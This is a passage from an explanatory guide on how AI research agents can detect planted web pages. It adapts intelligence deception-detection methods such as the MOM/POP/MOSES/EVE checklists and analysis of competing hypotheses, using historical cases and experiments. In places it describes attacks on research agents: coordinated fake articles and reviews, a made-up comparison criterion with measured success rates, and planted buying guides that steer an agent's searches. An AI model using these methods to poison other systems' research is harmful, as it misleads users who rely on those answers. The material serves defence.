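Counting websites instead of pages doesn't help much. Luo and colleagues tested this against their own attack with the made-up comparison measure, by attaching a warning to any measure that only one site had introduced. The warning lowered the attack's success rate from 20% to 15%. When the attacker used two sites, the rate fell only from 18.8% to 17.5%, a difference that could easily be chance. The researchers suggest looking for stronger evidence of independence, such as ownership links between publishers, page histories and when pages first appeared.

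### Count origins, not pages

A research agent can apply the arithmetic with a simple rule: count origins, not pages. For each claim that its conclusion depends on, it should:

1. List the supporting pages in the source ledger, with the origin of the claim on each.
2. Group pages that share an origin, and pages that one party could have written.
3. Put all pages of unknown origin in one group, unless there is positive evidence that some are separate.
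4. Give each group one likelihood ratio, as if it were a single report.

Positive evidence of independence is something a page could not have taken from the others, such as its own measurements, original photographs or an archived copy older than theirs. Different wording and a different domain are not enough, since both are easy to arrange.

Suppose five pages say that a portable heater's plug can melt. A regulator's notice describes the regulator's own laboratory test. Two newspapers quote the notice, and a blog summarises one of the newspapers. A forum user posted photographs of a melted plug, which a web archive dates to a month before the notice. The five pages have only two origins, the regulator's test and the forum user's photographs, so the agent should multiply two ratios, one for each origin.

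The third step will sometimes undercount independent sources. Five honest reviewers may each have tested the heater without publishing any proof, and the agent would count them as one source. That error is acceptable when somebody stands to profit from the claim. When nobody does, the agent can instead estimate the chance that the sources share an origin and calculate the combined ratio as in the newsletter example.

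This rule puts the eleven articles about the Apollo-9 in a single group. If the agent thinks there is an even chance that one party wrote them all, together they can change its conclusion no more than the single forum comment discussed earlier.

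## Testing whether someone is deceiving you

Putting all eleven Apollo-9 articles in one group limits the harm they can do, but it doesn't show whether anyone planted them. Posts by five honest bloggers who copied the same press release would also be grouped together. To tell the two cases apart, an agent has to ask who might want to deceive it, whether they could do it, and what traces the attempt would leave.

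### The four checklists

Richards Heuer and Randolph Pherson, two former American intelligence officers, included four checklists for detecting deception in their textbook on structured analysis. *Notes on Structured Analytic Techniques for Intelligence Analysis* (2021) reproduces them. The Mind Collection's *Deception Detection* credits the method to Pherson's earlier *Handbook of Analytic Tools & Techniques*. These are the questions in plain words.

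Motive, opportunity and means (MOM):

- What does the possible deceiver want?
- Through which channels could they feed you information?
- What would happen to them if you found out?
- Would they have to give away sensitive information to make the channel believable?
- Can they see whether the deception is working?

Past opposition practices (POP):

- Has this opponent deceived people before?
- Does the present case fit the pattern?
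- If it doesn't, is there any other precedent?
- If there is none, has something changed that would explain a new method now?

Manipulability of sources (MOSES):

- Could the opponent control or manipulate the source?
- Why do you consider the source reliable?
- Does the source have direct access to the information, or only indirect access?
- How good is the source's record?

Evaluation of evidence (EVE):

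- How accurate is the source's reporting, and have you checked the whole chain, including translations?
- Does the critical evidence hold up, including whatever the source heard from someone else?
- Does one kind of evidence conflict with another, such as a spy's report with an intercepted message?
- Do other sources corroborate it?
- Is anything missing that you would expect to see?

An agent that has graded its sources, traced their claims and counted the origins has already answered most of the questions in MOSES (manipulability of sources) and EVE (evaluation of evidence). MOM (motive, opportunity and means) and POP (past opposition practices) add something new because they cover the opponent.

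The main American training manuals don't contain the checklists. The CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer* (2009) presents 12 techniques, none of which tests for deception. The Defense Intelligence Agency's *A Tradecraft Primer* (2008) has only general questions about deception, such as whether it is involved in the issue under study and whether analysts are concerned about it in a report from a human source. But its questions for published material suit web pages well. They cover who wrote and published the piece, what they have published before, and their purpose, motives and biases.

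The DIA manual also says that analysts too often leave deception to a separate review, when they should consider it while checking the source and the content. An agent can do both. It can ask who wrote a page and why as it reads, since this takes little effort, and reserve the slower, full checklists for a few claims.

### Why deception leaves traces

The theory behind such questions comes largely from R. V. Jones, who ran scientific intelligence for Britain's Air Ministry during the Second World War, and the American deception researcher Barton Whaley. A deceiver has to hide something real and show something false. Both have many observable features, and the deceiver can rarely get them all right. Jones observed that a perfect imitation would have to be the real thing. A deception therefore usually leaves an incongruity, a detail that doesn't fit the false story.

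The more different channels you check, the more likely you are to find an incongruity, especially if the deceiver did not prepare for some of them. On the night before the Normandy landings, for example, British bombers dropped strips of metal foil over the Channel so that German radar would show fleets approaching other parts of the coast. The foil worked against radar, but a patrol boat in the right place would have found a few small launches where the fleet should have been.

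Michael Bennett and Edward Waltz turned this idea into a procedure in *Counterdeception Principles and Applications for National Security* (2007). The analyst works out what reports to expect from each channel under each explanation, including deception, and compares these predictions with the actual reports. The analyst then looks for new information where the predictions differ most.

Someone faking a product might neglect to fake second-hand listings, spare parts and complaints about late deliveries. The man who made up the Apollo-9 wristband wrote fake reviews and rankings, but nobody could have bought one or tried to return it. An agent would have learned very little from a twelfth review, but it might have exposed the fabrication by searching for anyone who had owned the band.

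An analyst can notice an incongruity and still miss the deception by explaining it away. Heuer (1981), in *Strategic Deception and Counterdeception*, argued that deceptions which reinforce what the target already believes seldom fail, because people interpret conflicting evidence to fit their beliefs. In an extreme example he gave from the British double-cross operation, the British tried to discredit one of the German agents they had turned, hoping to make their other double agents look more trustworthy. The Germans went on believing the agent was loyal, no matter how blatantly suspicious his behavior was.

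Heuer thought that reading reports one at a time made this worse, because no single report is enough to change an analyst's mind and nobody goes back over the whole set. Research agents also read a little at a time. Because more information and greater alertness are often not enough, Heuer recommended aids to analysis and, in some circumstances, a separate staff for detecting deception. The nearest equivalent for an agent is probably a second model that sees all the evidence on one claim together, but not the draft report.

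The theory predicts that deceptions contain incongruities, but honest reports contain them too, because witnesses misremember, translators make mistakes and people exaggerate. So an incongruity alone doesn't prove deception. The CIA learned this through a case in which a Soviet defector suffered.

### Yuri Nosenko

In June 1962 Yuri Nosenko, an officer in the KGB, the Soviet security service, offered the CIA information in Geneva. He defected in February 1964, less than three months after President Kennedy's assassination. He said he had reviewed the KGB's file on the assassin, Lee Harvey Oswald, and that the KGB had never recruited Oswald.

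An earlier defector, Anatoliy Golitsyn, had warned that the KGB would send false defectors to discredit him. Some CIA officers concluded that Nosenko was one of them. From April 1964 the agency held him without charge for more than three years, much of it in solitary confinement. It cleared him in 1968 and later hired him as a consultant.

According to *Remembering Richards J Heuer*, Heuer feared in 1975 that his position in the dispute would block his career in operations. A neighbour suggested that he join a CIA unit working on analytic methods instead. His *Nosenko: Five Paths to Judgment* (1987) describes five ways people had tried to decide whether the defector was genuine.

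The motive approach is to ask what the KGB would gain by sending Nosenko. Suspicious officers suggested several motives: discrediting Golitsyn, protecting a Soviet spy inside the CIA, and clearing Moscow of Kennedy's murder. Each was plausible, but a motive shows only that a deception would be useful. The Kennedy motive also can't explain why Nosenko first approached the CIA 17 months before the assassination.

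The anomalies approach involves looking for contradictions, and Nosenko's story had many. He had claimed to be a lieutenant colonel when he was a captain, and he had invented a telegram recalling him to Moscow. His interrogators took such lies as signs of KGB control. They paid too little attention to the possibility that he was a real defector who exaggerated to make himself seem more valuable. John Hart, who reviewed the case for the CIA in 1976, found that other contradictions came from inaccurate records of the early meetings, and that interrogators had used these mistakes against him.

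In the litmus-test approach, the analyst compares a doubtful source with one already known to be good. The officers who suspected Nosenko used Golitsyn as their standard, so they concluded that Nosenko was lying wherever the two disagreed. When other Soviet sources vouched for Nosenko, the officers began to suspect them too. The test works only if the standard is reliable and analysts let other evidence overrule it. Later defectors, who had no connection with Golitsyn, generally supported Nosenko.

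One test compares what the source has given away with what an opponent would plausibly sacrifice. In March 1964, CIA officers wrote that Nosenko's intelligence on Soviet affairs was "practically nil" and that this alone cast doubt on him. An internal critic later called that assessment incorrect. Three people in the clandestine service had the background to assess the intelligence, but nobody had consulted them.

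Even an accurate account of what Nosenko gave would have been hard to interpret. He helped to expose John Vassall, a Soviet spy in the British Admiralty, but suspicious officers could reply that Golitsyn had already put the British on Vassall's trail, so the KGB had lost little. Such losses are informative only if the analyst knows what the opponent still considered worth protecting.

The fifth approach is to make predictions and see whether they come true. If the KGB had sent Nosenko to protect a spy inside the CIA, investigators should eventually have found the spy, and years of hostile questioning might have produced a confession. Nosenko never confessed, and the hunt damaged the careers of loyal officers but found no spy. Heuer concluded that Nosenko was genuine and that analysts should combine all five approaches, since people on both sides had relied too heavily on one or two.

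Tennent Bagley, Nosenko's first case officer, did not accept this and kept arguing that Nosenko was a plant. In 1979 a congressional committee concluded that Nosenko had lied about Oswald. That is compatible with Heuer's finding, because a source can lie about one subject without working for an opponent. An AI agent should therefore record the suspicion that a source is lying separately from the suspicion that the source works for an opponent.

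The CIA could also have used Nosenko's information without first deciding whether to trust him. He warned of hidden microphones in the American embassy in Moscow, and searchers could check by opening the walls, regardless of who had sent him. A research agent can likewise take checkable leads from a suspect page and rely only on what it finds elsewhere.

### When missing evidence becomes proof

Analysts made a similar mistake about Iraq's government before the 2003 invasion, though they had some excuse. In November 1990, American intelligence agencies had judged that Iraq was unlikely to have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s, because they had detected no coordinated programme. After the Gulf War, they discovered that Iraq had hidden such a programme and had been much closer to a weapon than they thought.

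According to *Case Study*, the presidential commission's account of the failure, analysts then started from the reasonable hypothesis that Iraq was probably still hiding weapons, but over time they began to presume it. They required evidence that Iraq did *not* have the weapons, and some treated contrary information as a sign of continued concealment.

The clearest example concerned high-strength aluminium tubes that Iraq was trying to buy. Most agencies believed they were for centrifuges, which enrich uranium. But the tubes had exactly the same dimensions and were made of the same material as tubes in conventional rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. When Iraq said these were for rockets too, analysts called this a "cover story". The Commission concluded that the analysts had built a theory that "almost could not be disproved". After the war, investigators judged that rockets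 were the best explanation.

A likelihood ratio shows what went wrong. Suppose Iraq was certain to say "rockets" if the tubes were for rockets, and 90% likely to say so if they were for centrifuges. The statement then multiplies the odds on centrifuges by 0.9, which makes it very weak evidence for rockets. However skilled Iraq was at deception, the statement could not be evidence for centrifuges. The matching dimensions deserved far more weight, since rocket tubes would naturally match and centrifuge tubes would match only by coincidence or elaborate planning.

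Analysts need to distinguish missing signs of deception from missing traces of the reported event. Heuer and Pherson warn that the lack of any sign of deception doesn't rule it out, because a good deception shows none. That is correct, but it only justifies keeping a suspicion, not strengthening it. The last question in EVE is about traces that a real event should have left. If those are missing, that is evidence against the event, and the evidence is stronger the more likely a search was to find them.

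If a product recall happened, for instance, a search of the regulator's site might find it 95% of the time, so an empty result divides the odds of a recall by 20. For a fault that only a handful of owners would have noticed, a search might succeed 10% of the time, so an empty result only multiplies the odds by 0.9. Agents that treat every empty search as suspicious will most often wrongly doubt claims about small firms and neglected subjects.

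### How often an alarm is right

Even a good test gives mostly false alarms when deception is rare. Suppose a test flags 90% of planted pages and 10% of honest ones. Out of 1,000 pages, the results depend on how many somebody planted:

| Planted pages | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (1%) | 9 | 99 | 8% |
| 100 (10%) | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| 500 (50%) | 450 | 50 | 90% |

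An agent that discarded every flagged page in the first row would lose eleven honest pages for each planted page it removed. For nine in ten flagged pages to be planted, the test could flag only about one honest page in a thousand.

These error rates are illustrative. Nobody seems to have published error rates for the four checklists, and the real rate on honest sources may well be worse than 10%. The Mind Collection tries the questions on the film *Interstellar*, in which a stranded scientist fakes data so that a spaceship will come and rescue him. The answers show that he had the motive and the means, and that nobody could check his data. But the article acknowledges that much the same was true of the other scientist the crew could have visited, who turned out to have found a habitable planet.

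The share of planted pages is also hard to estimate. Heuer pointed out that people judge how common something is by how easily they remember examples, and successful deceptions are much more memorable than cases without deception. Historians write books about the double agent Garbo, but few about spies who reported what they saw. A model that has learned about intelligence from those books may have the same bias, and a prompt full of warnings about fakes could strengthen it.

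The rate varies by subject. The test with shopping questions about some 151 brands found risky sites in 4% to 15% of three chatbots' answers. The test counted answers rather than pages, but it suggests that product recommendations are closer to the second row of the table than a subject like the boiling point of ethanol is, because nobody would profit from planting a page about that.

The easiest way to improve the test is therefore to run it where deception is more common. If the agent runs the checklists only on claims with a clear beneficiary, the share of planted pages among those it checks might rise from 1% to 10%, and half the alarms would be correct without any change to the questions. But the agent has then already used the beneficiary as evidence, so it must not count the same motive again when it reaches MOM.

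### Testing one web page

Suppose a user asks which filter jug removes lead from tap water. The agent finds a site whose owner calls it a testing laboratory. The site ranks an unfamiliar brand first, with a reported 99% of the lead removed. Three blogs recommend the same jug, and all cite this test. The recommendation would affect someone's health, the maker would clearly profit, and all the evidence comes from one source, so the full deception test is worth running.

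| Question | What public data can show | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Motive | Whether the page's shopping links earn a commission | Whether the maker paid for the ranking |
| Channels | How easily anyone could publish on these sites | Whether one person wrote all four pages |
| Risks and costs | Whether a named company has a reputation to lose | What an anonymous owner would lose |
| Feedback | That anyone can ask a chatbot about the jug | Whether the maker is doing so |
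| Past practice | Rulings against a named owner, and earlier fake reviews | The record of an owner who has concealed their name |
| Control and record | Archived versions, and signs that the site changed hands | Private agreements with the maker |
| Access | Photographs, methods and a laboratory's accreditation | Whether the test took place as described |
| Evidence | Official certificates, customer complaints and conflicting tests | Tests that nobody published |

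Public data are most useful for EVE and least useful for MOM. The agent can guess a motive in seconds, but the guess is weak evidence of deception, because an honest maker with an excellent filter would also want people to buy it. A concealed owner is also weak evidence, since many honest people keep their names out of domain records. The risks and costs help mainly when they are high. A well-known consumer magazine would lose a great deal by inventing a test, whereas the owner of a new site can abandon it and buy another.

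The critical evidence is the laboratory result. Certification bodies such as NSF publish lists of filters they have certified to remove lead, so the agent should look there first. It should also look for the full test report, and for reviews by people who bought the jug and weren't paid to review it.

Suppose the agent finds neither a report on the jug nor any customers. If about 10% of pages in this situation are planted, the odds that this one is planted start at 1:9. The agent judges that a missing report is three times as likely for a planted page as for an honest one, and missing customers four times as likely. Multiplying the odds by both ratios would give 12:9, or 57%. But a genuine jug that went on sale last month might lack both because it is new, so the two gaps aren't independent evidence. Treating them as one finding with a ratio of five gives 5:9, or about 36%.

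At 36%, the agent has no grounds for calling the page a fake, but it can still recommend a certified jug and say that it found no independent evidence for the unfamiliar one. If the certification list had included the unfamiliar jug, the agent could have cited the list for the jug's performance, whether or not the page was fake. Proving that someone planted a page doesn't prove its claim false, since sellers also plant true claims about good products.

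### When to start and when to stop

Heuer and Pherson list seven warning signs that should make an analyst consider deception:

- The possible deceiver has done it before.
- Key information arrives when one side has a great deal to gain or lose.
- The source's good faith is in doubt.
- The analysis depends on a single critical item.
- Accepting the information would overturn a key assumption or judgement.
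- Accepting it would lead the client to spend or divert significant resources.
- The possible deceiver can see how the target is reacting.

On the web, some of these signs are nearly always present. Most pages come from people the agent knows nothing about, and anyone can question a chatbot to see how it responds. If one sign were enough to trigger the full test, the agent would test nearly everything and get the false alarms in the first row of the table. A more selective rule is to run the test when all three of these conditions hold: a mistake would have serious consequences, somebody identifiable would gain from it, and the conclusion rests on one or two origins. The agent should also run it when a known deceiver is active on the subject, even if several origins seem to agree.

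The conditions for testing can miss the most effective deceptions, which support what the target already believes and so don't seem to need testing. To catch some of these, the agent could run the checklists on a few randomly chosen claims that fit its existing beliefs.

Before it begins, the agent should write down what evidence would clear the page of suspicion. For the filter jug, that might be the full report on an accredited laboratory's own site. If the agent thinks it is 20 times as likely to find this report if the page is genuine than if it was planted, finding it cuts the odds of planting from 5:9 to 5:180, a probability of about 3%. The agent should then drop the suspicion, mark it as closed in the source ledger, and restore the page's ordinary grades. It shouldn't object that a deceiver could have created the laboratory too, unless it has separate evidence of that, such as an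 accreditation number that belongs to someone else.

The agent should also limit the search in advance, perhaps to three further queries through a different search service. Nosenko's interrogators had no such limit and treated each year without a confession as a reason to continue. If those queries don't settle the matter, the agent leaves the 36% in the ledger unchanged. It can also keep deception as one of several explanations and compare them by analysis of competing hypotheses, using the checklist answers as evidence.

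## Comparing competing explanations

Analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) is a method for weighing several explanations of the same evidence at once. Richards Heuer developed it for CIA analysts and published it in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), a book based on articles he wrote for the agency between 1978 and 1986. He thought most analysts picked the answer that seemed most likely, checked whether the evidence fitted it, and stopped looking if it did. They often missed that the same evidence fitted other answers just as well.

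### Israel in October 1973

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973. The day before, Israeli military intelligence still rated war as unlikely. Its main assumption, which became known as "the conception", was that Egypt would not fight until it had aircraft or missiles that could strike deep inside Israel, and that Syria would not fight without Egypt. The CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer* lists another unchallenged assumption from that year, that the Arab states lacked the coordination for a surprise attack.

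Egypt moved its army up to the Suez Canal under cover of an exercise. It had held such exercises before, and when Israel went on alert that spring, no attack followed. Troops massing at the canal fitted both an exercise and an invasion, so their presence did little to help distinguish the two. In the last days before the war, the Soviet Union flew its advisers' families out of Egypt and Syria, which was much harder to explain if Egypt was only holding an exercise.

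The Agranat Commission, Israel's official inquiry, concluded in 1974 that military intelligence had received ample warning but had misread it because of the conception. It recommended removing the head of military intelligence, Eli Zeira. If analysts had written down "exercise" and "invasion" side by side, they would have had to ask which of the signs an exercise could not explain, though this would not have settled the matter.

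### Heuer's eight steps

Heuer's chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* sets out the method:

1. List the possible explanations, preferably with people who see the problem differently.
2. List the evidence for and against each one, including your own assumptions and anything you would expect to see but don't.
3. Draw a table with the explanations across the top and the evidence down the side. Take one item at a time and mark whether it is consistent with each explanation.
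4. Reword the explanations if necessary, and remove items that don't help to separate them.
5. Rank the explanations by how much evidence contradicts them.
6. Check how far the ranking depends on a few items, and what would happen if those were wrong or faked.
7. Report how likely every explanation is, including the ones you rejected.
8. Say what future events would change your mind.

Heuer considered the third step the most important. He compared it to a doctor interpreting a high temperature, which shows that a patient is ill but does little to identify the illness. The fifth step applies the same idea by giving more weight to evidence that contradicts an explanation, because anyone can draw up a long list of evidence that fits a reasonable one.

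In the first step, Heuer separated unproven explanations from disproved ones. Deception is often unproven, so he wanted analysts to keep it on the list at least until they had searched for it systematically. His example was India's nuclear tests in 1998. American intelligence had seen no sign that India would test soon, but that meant little if India was hiding its preparations well.

### The filter jug as a matrix

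Take the filter jug from the previous section again, with slightly different evidence. A site reports that the jug removes 99% of the lead from tap water. There are three explanations:

- **Sound:** the site tested the jug properly and the figure is right.
- **Careless:** the site tested it honestly but got the figure wrong.
- **Planted:** someone who profits from the jug had these pages written, and no test took place.

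A later version of ACH, by Heuer and Randolph Pherson, scores an inconsistent item −1 and a highly inconsistent one −2, and leaves positive scores out of the total.

| Evidence | Sound | Careless | Planted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three blogs recommend the jug and cite the test | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| A consumer magazine measured 70% for the same jug | −2 | Fits | Fits |
| The agent can't find a full test report | −1 | Fits | Fits |
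| The test and all three blogs appeared within two days | −1 | −1 | Fits |
| The site has six years of archived tests, including a bad review of the same maker's earlier jug | Fits | Fits | −2 |
| Total | −4 | −1 | −2 |

The first item fits everything, so the agent discards it. "Careless" has the least against it and comes first.

This ranking depends on the last item, so the agent checks it and learns that the site changed hands a year ago. The old tests are not evidence about the new owner, so the agent removes that item. "Planted" then scores 0 and ranks ahead of "careless" at −1. Heuer suggested marking how easily someone could fake each item, which would have drawn attention to the archive early.

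But the 0 for "planted" is weaker evidence of deception than it looks. A deceiver could have arranged almost anything, so almost nothing contradicts that explanation. Ranking explanations by how much evidence contradicts them favours those that rule out the least, such as a vague suspicion of deception.

Probabilities reduce this problem. Leaving aside the possibility that the test was sound, suppose a missing report is 1.5 times as likely if the pages were planted as it is if the site was careless. Suppose also that the three blogs appearing within two days, counted as one finding, are three times as likely if the pages were planted. The magazine's figure is equally likely either way, so together the findings multiply the odds of planting by 4.5. If careless tests were initially three times as common as planted ones, the odds become 4.5 to 3, and planting is 60% likely. If they were ten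 times as common, planting is only 31% likely. The matrix is identical in both cases because it doesn't include how common each explanation is.

The calculation also uses the three blogs dropped from the matrix. They are consistent with every explanation, but they may be more likely under some than others.

### Adding deception and probabilities

Stech and Elsässer, of the American research organisation MITRE, argued in *Midway Revisited* (2004) that plain ACH could make analysts easier to deceive. They thought it encouraged people to ask how likely an explanation is given the evidence, and to forget how likely the evidence would be if the explanation were false. A deceiver can exploit this by faking a sign that people associate with an activity but that also has other causes.

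Their example was the detection of krypton gas, which they treated as a by-product of uranium enrichment. Companies also use krypton to test pipelines for leaks. Suppose the chance of an enrichment programme is 10% before any krypton is detected, and a programme would release detectable krypton 90% of the time. If other sources produce it only 1% of the time, detecting it raises the chance of a programme to 91%. In a country full of pipelines, where other sources produce it half the time, the chance rises only to 17%. A government that wanted to frighten its neighbours could also release the gas deliberately.

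In their version, called ACH-CD (for counter-deception), the analyst lists specific deceptions among the explanations and adds "other" to make the list complete. The analyst then estimates how likely each item of evidence is if a given explanation is true, and how likely it is if that explanation is false. Their criticism of Heuer is slightly unfair, because his chapter suggests putting the first of these probabilities in each cell, though only as an optional refinement.

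Stech and Elsässer also distinguished local from global deception. An analyst can't tell from a single false report whether a greedy informant invented it (local) or a double agent passed it on as part of an organised deception (global). Across many reports from different channels, an organised deception should form a consistent pattern, while the informant's lies are unlikely to. An AI agent can apply this to web pages by checking whether their errors all favour the same party.

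They illustrated the method with the Battle of Midway in June 1942. Japan planned to seize Midway Island and destroy the American carriers that came to retake it. The Americans had reconstructed over 90% of the plan, partly by breaking codes, and used false radio traffic to suggest that their carriers were still in the South-West Pacific. The carriers were waiting near Midway, and they sank four Japanese carriers.

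Japanese planners had thought of an ambush during their own exercises. According to Stech and Elsässer, the planners raised and dismissed the possibilities one at a time and never compared all the evidence with all the explanations. Stech and Elsässer made that comparison for 18 items of evidence, first with ACH and then with ACH-CD.

| American response | Items against, ACH | Items against, ACH-CD |
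|---|---|---|
| Surprised, then sends carriers to retake Midway | 9 | 9 |
| Surprised, and does not respond | 6 | 8 |
| Not surprised, with carriers waiting near Midway | 7 | 7 |

Plain ACH would have ranked the wrong explanation first under Heuer's rule of least inconsistency, while ACH-CD would have ranked the right one first. The top explanation leads by only one item in each case, so the counts mainly show that the response Japan was relying on was no safer to assume than the others.

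The result is dramatic only when they put their probabilities into a Bayesian network, a program that calculates how each piece of evidence should change the probability of each explanation.

| American response | Starting estimate | April | May | 3 June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surprised, then sends carriers | 70% | 69% | 29% | Under 2% |
| Surprised, and does not respond | 20% | 20% | 1% | Under 1% |
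| Carriers waiting near Midway | 9% | 10% | 70% | 98% |

Stech and Elsässer chose these probabilities themselves, six decades after the battle and knowing how it ended. The 98% therefore illustrates how the method works but is not evidence that Japanese officers would have reached the same answer in time.

Their most practical suggestion may be to look for evidence that fits some explanations but not others. For example, a Japanese feint towards New Guinea or Australia might have revealed that the carriers weren't in that region, even though radio traffic indicated they were.

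### Experiments with analysts

In *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (2004), Cheikes, Brown and colleagues tested whether ACH reduces confirmation bias, the habit of giving more weight to evidence that supports what one already believes. The study appeared in a journal in 2008 with Paul Lehner as lead author. The participants were 24 employees of a research company, half of whom had worked as intelligence analysts. They read 60 pieces of evidence in four rounds and judged three explanations for the 1989 gun turret explosion on the battleship USS *Iowa*. Twelve participants used ACH.

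The researchers measured the bias by checking whether people who favoured an explanation after one round rated the next round's evidence as stronger support for it. A correlation of 0 would mean no such link. Among people with no experience as analysts, the correlation was 0.77 without ACH and 0.19 with it. Among those with experience, it was 0.18 without ACH and 0.30 with it, a difference that could easily be chance.

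The gain for beginners is large, but it comes from comparing seven people with five. The researchers also arranged the evidence so that the early rounds favoured two explanations and the full set favoured the third. On average, neither group ended up preferring the third.

Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) ran a larger test with a right answer in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*. They randomly assigned 50 British intelligence analysts to receive ACH training before or after the experiment, and told the first group to use ACH. The analysts had to work out which of four invented tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population and how common 12 characteristics, such as speaking a certain language, were in each tribe. If the characteristics are treated as independent, the correct probabilities were 46%, 31%, 15% and 8%.

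Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, examined the written work of the same 50 people, so the two papers draw on one experiment and should count as one origin.

| | Used ACH | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in each probability | 26 points | 21 points |
| Sum of the four probabilities | 177% | 154% |
| Picked the likeliest tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
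| Used the tribes' population shares | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Conclusion matched their own scoring | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |
| Correlation between rated and actual usefulness of the evidence | 0.68 | 0.17 |

ACH did not improve accuracy. The evidence that it did harm is weaker, because the differences in the first two rows could be due to chance. But people in the ACH group were clearly less likely to use the population shares or to reach conclusions that matched their own scoring.

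Analysts using Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) were much better at recognising which evidence was useful, but their final probabilities were no more accurate. Mandel and colleagues suspect the cause is the scoring rule, which gives each item of evidence 0, −1 or −2 and ignores any support for an explanation.

Only 5 of the 25 analysts followed that rule and relied on inconsistent evidence alone, while 19 also counted evidence in favour. Only one applied the scores consistently from item to item. The analysts had received half a day of training, so the experiment tested ACH as an organisation taught it and analysts used it, which may differ from ACH as Heuer intended it.

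In a 2019 experiment by Whitesmith that used an intelligence scenario, ACH reduced neither confirmation bias nor the effect of the order in which people read the evidence, according to *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*. The sample was 7 British intelligence staff and 39 staff and students from King's College London, according to a reader's notes on the web annotation site Hypothesis (2024), so it included too few intelligence staff to show much about professionals.

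### What worked better

Mandel and colleagues got better results by correcting the analysts' answers afterwards. Suppose an analyst gives four explanations 20%, 30%, 40% and 30%. These add up to 120%, so the correction takes 5 points off each. Correcting the answers this way reduced the average error from 23 points to 15. Averaging all 50 analysts' corrected answers reduced it to 9 points, 61% below the original, and averaging just two or three analysts' answers gave most of the benefit of averaging.

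For context on the 61%, answering 25% for every tribe would have given an error of 13.5 points, which is better than the typical analyst even after correction. Averaging random answers reduced the error by a similar amount, because averages drift towards the middle. The analysts' averaged answers did contain real information, since larger groups of analysts ranked the tribes more accurately and larger groups of random answers did not. But repeating the tribes' population shares would have given an error of 9.5 points, almost as good as averaging 50 analysts. The easiest improvement would have been to start from those shares, but ACH does not include that step.

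Training in probability may also help. *Developing expert political judgment* (2016) reports that less than an hour of training improved accuracy by 6% to 11% in a four-year series of forecasting tournaments.

### How defenders reply

Mandel and colleagues expect defenders of ACH to object that the tribe problem is too tidy, because real analysts rarely get exact percentages or a complete list of explanations. They answer that a method that fails on an easy problem is unlikely to succeed on a harder one. That reply is fair for scoring explanations, but less so for the first step, coming up with them. The experiment supplied all four explanations, so it couldn't show whether ACH helps people think of one they would have missed. The researchers also told the analysts that a truth serum had made the captive honest, so the experiment didn't test ACH against deception.

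The ACH group ranked the tribes no better than the untrained group, which counts against another defence, that ACH aims to rank explanations and doesn't promise exact probabilities. The annotator on Hypothesis suggests that professional analysts may show little confirmation bias because Heuer's ideas have already spread through the profession. If so, experiments on these analysts would understate what he achieved, though nobody seems to have tested this.

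Heuer claimed that ACH improves the odds of reaching a correct answer, though it doesn't guarantee one, and that it leaves a record showing where two analysts disagree. The experiments cast doubt on the first claim. The second is more plausible, but in 9 of 25 cases the analyst's conclusion didn't match their own matrix, and a record like that would mislead anyone who relied on it.

### Language models and ACH

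Researchers have started to build ACH and similar methods into AI tools. *Before the Action* (2026), a benchmark for generating hypotheses, includes ACH among several analytic skills for models. The ACH skill marks each item of evidence as consistent, inconsistent or not applicable. *GroundWork* (2026) describes a tool in which an analyst writes rival judgements and checks them against a set of documents with a model's help. The evaluation used worked scenarios in intelligence, law and medicine and feedback from experts, which can show whether the tool seems useful but not whether it makes conclusions more accurate.

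*Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) tested 14 leading models and found that those most likely to reach the right conclusion under neutral conditions were often the easiest to push towards a different one. If this holds for research agents, choosing the most capable model won't stop a user's leading question or a batch of one-sided pages from skewing a comparison of explanations.

Heuer designed the matrix partly because few people can keep several explanations in mind while checking each item against all of them. A model can read the whole table at once, so it may gain less from the layout than from keeping the judgements apart. The following procedure would do that, but it is untested:

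1. One model lists the explanations, including a specific account of who might have planted the pages and what they would have written.
2. A second model, which hasn't seen the draft report, estimates how likely each item is under each explanation. It judges one item at a time, with the explanations in random order.
3. Ordinary software combines these estimates with how common each explanation is, and makes the results add up to 100%.
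4. The software repeats the calculation with each origin removed in turn, and flags any origin whose removal changes the leading explanation.

Averaging the estimates of two or three different models should reduce random errors. Repeated runs of one model would help less, because they probably share the same mistakes. Neither method helps if the criteria for the comparison came from a planted page, which is a separate attack that needs its own defence.

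When two explanations remain about equally likely, the agent should search for something they predict differently. For the filter jug, it could read the other rankings the site has published since the new owner took over. A careless tester would make mistakes in favour of many brands, while a site that the maker controls would probably keep favouring the maker's own products.

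## Keeping planted pages from steering the research

In the filter jug comparison, the user had already said that lead was what mattered. Most requests are less specific. Someone who asks for the best portable power station hasn't said how to weigh capacity against noise, so the agent takes its criteria partly from the pages it reads, and anyone can supply a criterion by publishing a buying guide.

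An agent chooses its next queries based on what it has just read, so if it reads early on that buyers overlook some measure, it will probably search for that measure. The person who wrote the early page may also have written the pages it finds, specifically for that search. The agent can then check every product's score without considering whether the measure matters. Few researchers have studied this weakness. Only 9 of the 34 security studies that Luo and colleagues surveyed deal with planning at all.

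### The Trust

Soviet intelligence used a similar approach against exiles and foreign governments in the 1920s. Roth (2025), in *The Trust*, recounts how the secret police ran a supposed monarchist resistance movement under that code name. From November 1922 its envoy, Alexander Yakushev, toured Europe with a prepared message that communism was dying from within and that foreign intervention would only unite Russians behind the Bolsheviks. He said the Trust would do all the spying inside Russia and pass on the results.

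A foreign service could check very little of this, but the message affected which questions seemed worth asking. A service that believed the regime was fading had little reason to find out how strong it was. According to Wraga (1950), in *THE 'TRUST' THE HISTORY OF A SOVIET PROVOCATION OPERATION*, some exiled monarchists reduced the whole question to who should rule Russia next. Wraga, who had run the Russian desk of Polish intelligence, writes that sealed envelopes with answers to nearly all the services' questions arrived almost weekly by diplomatic pouch, and that the connection "monopolized" their work.

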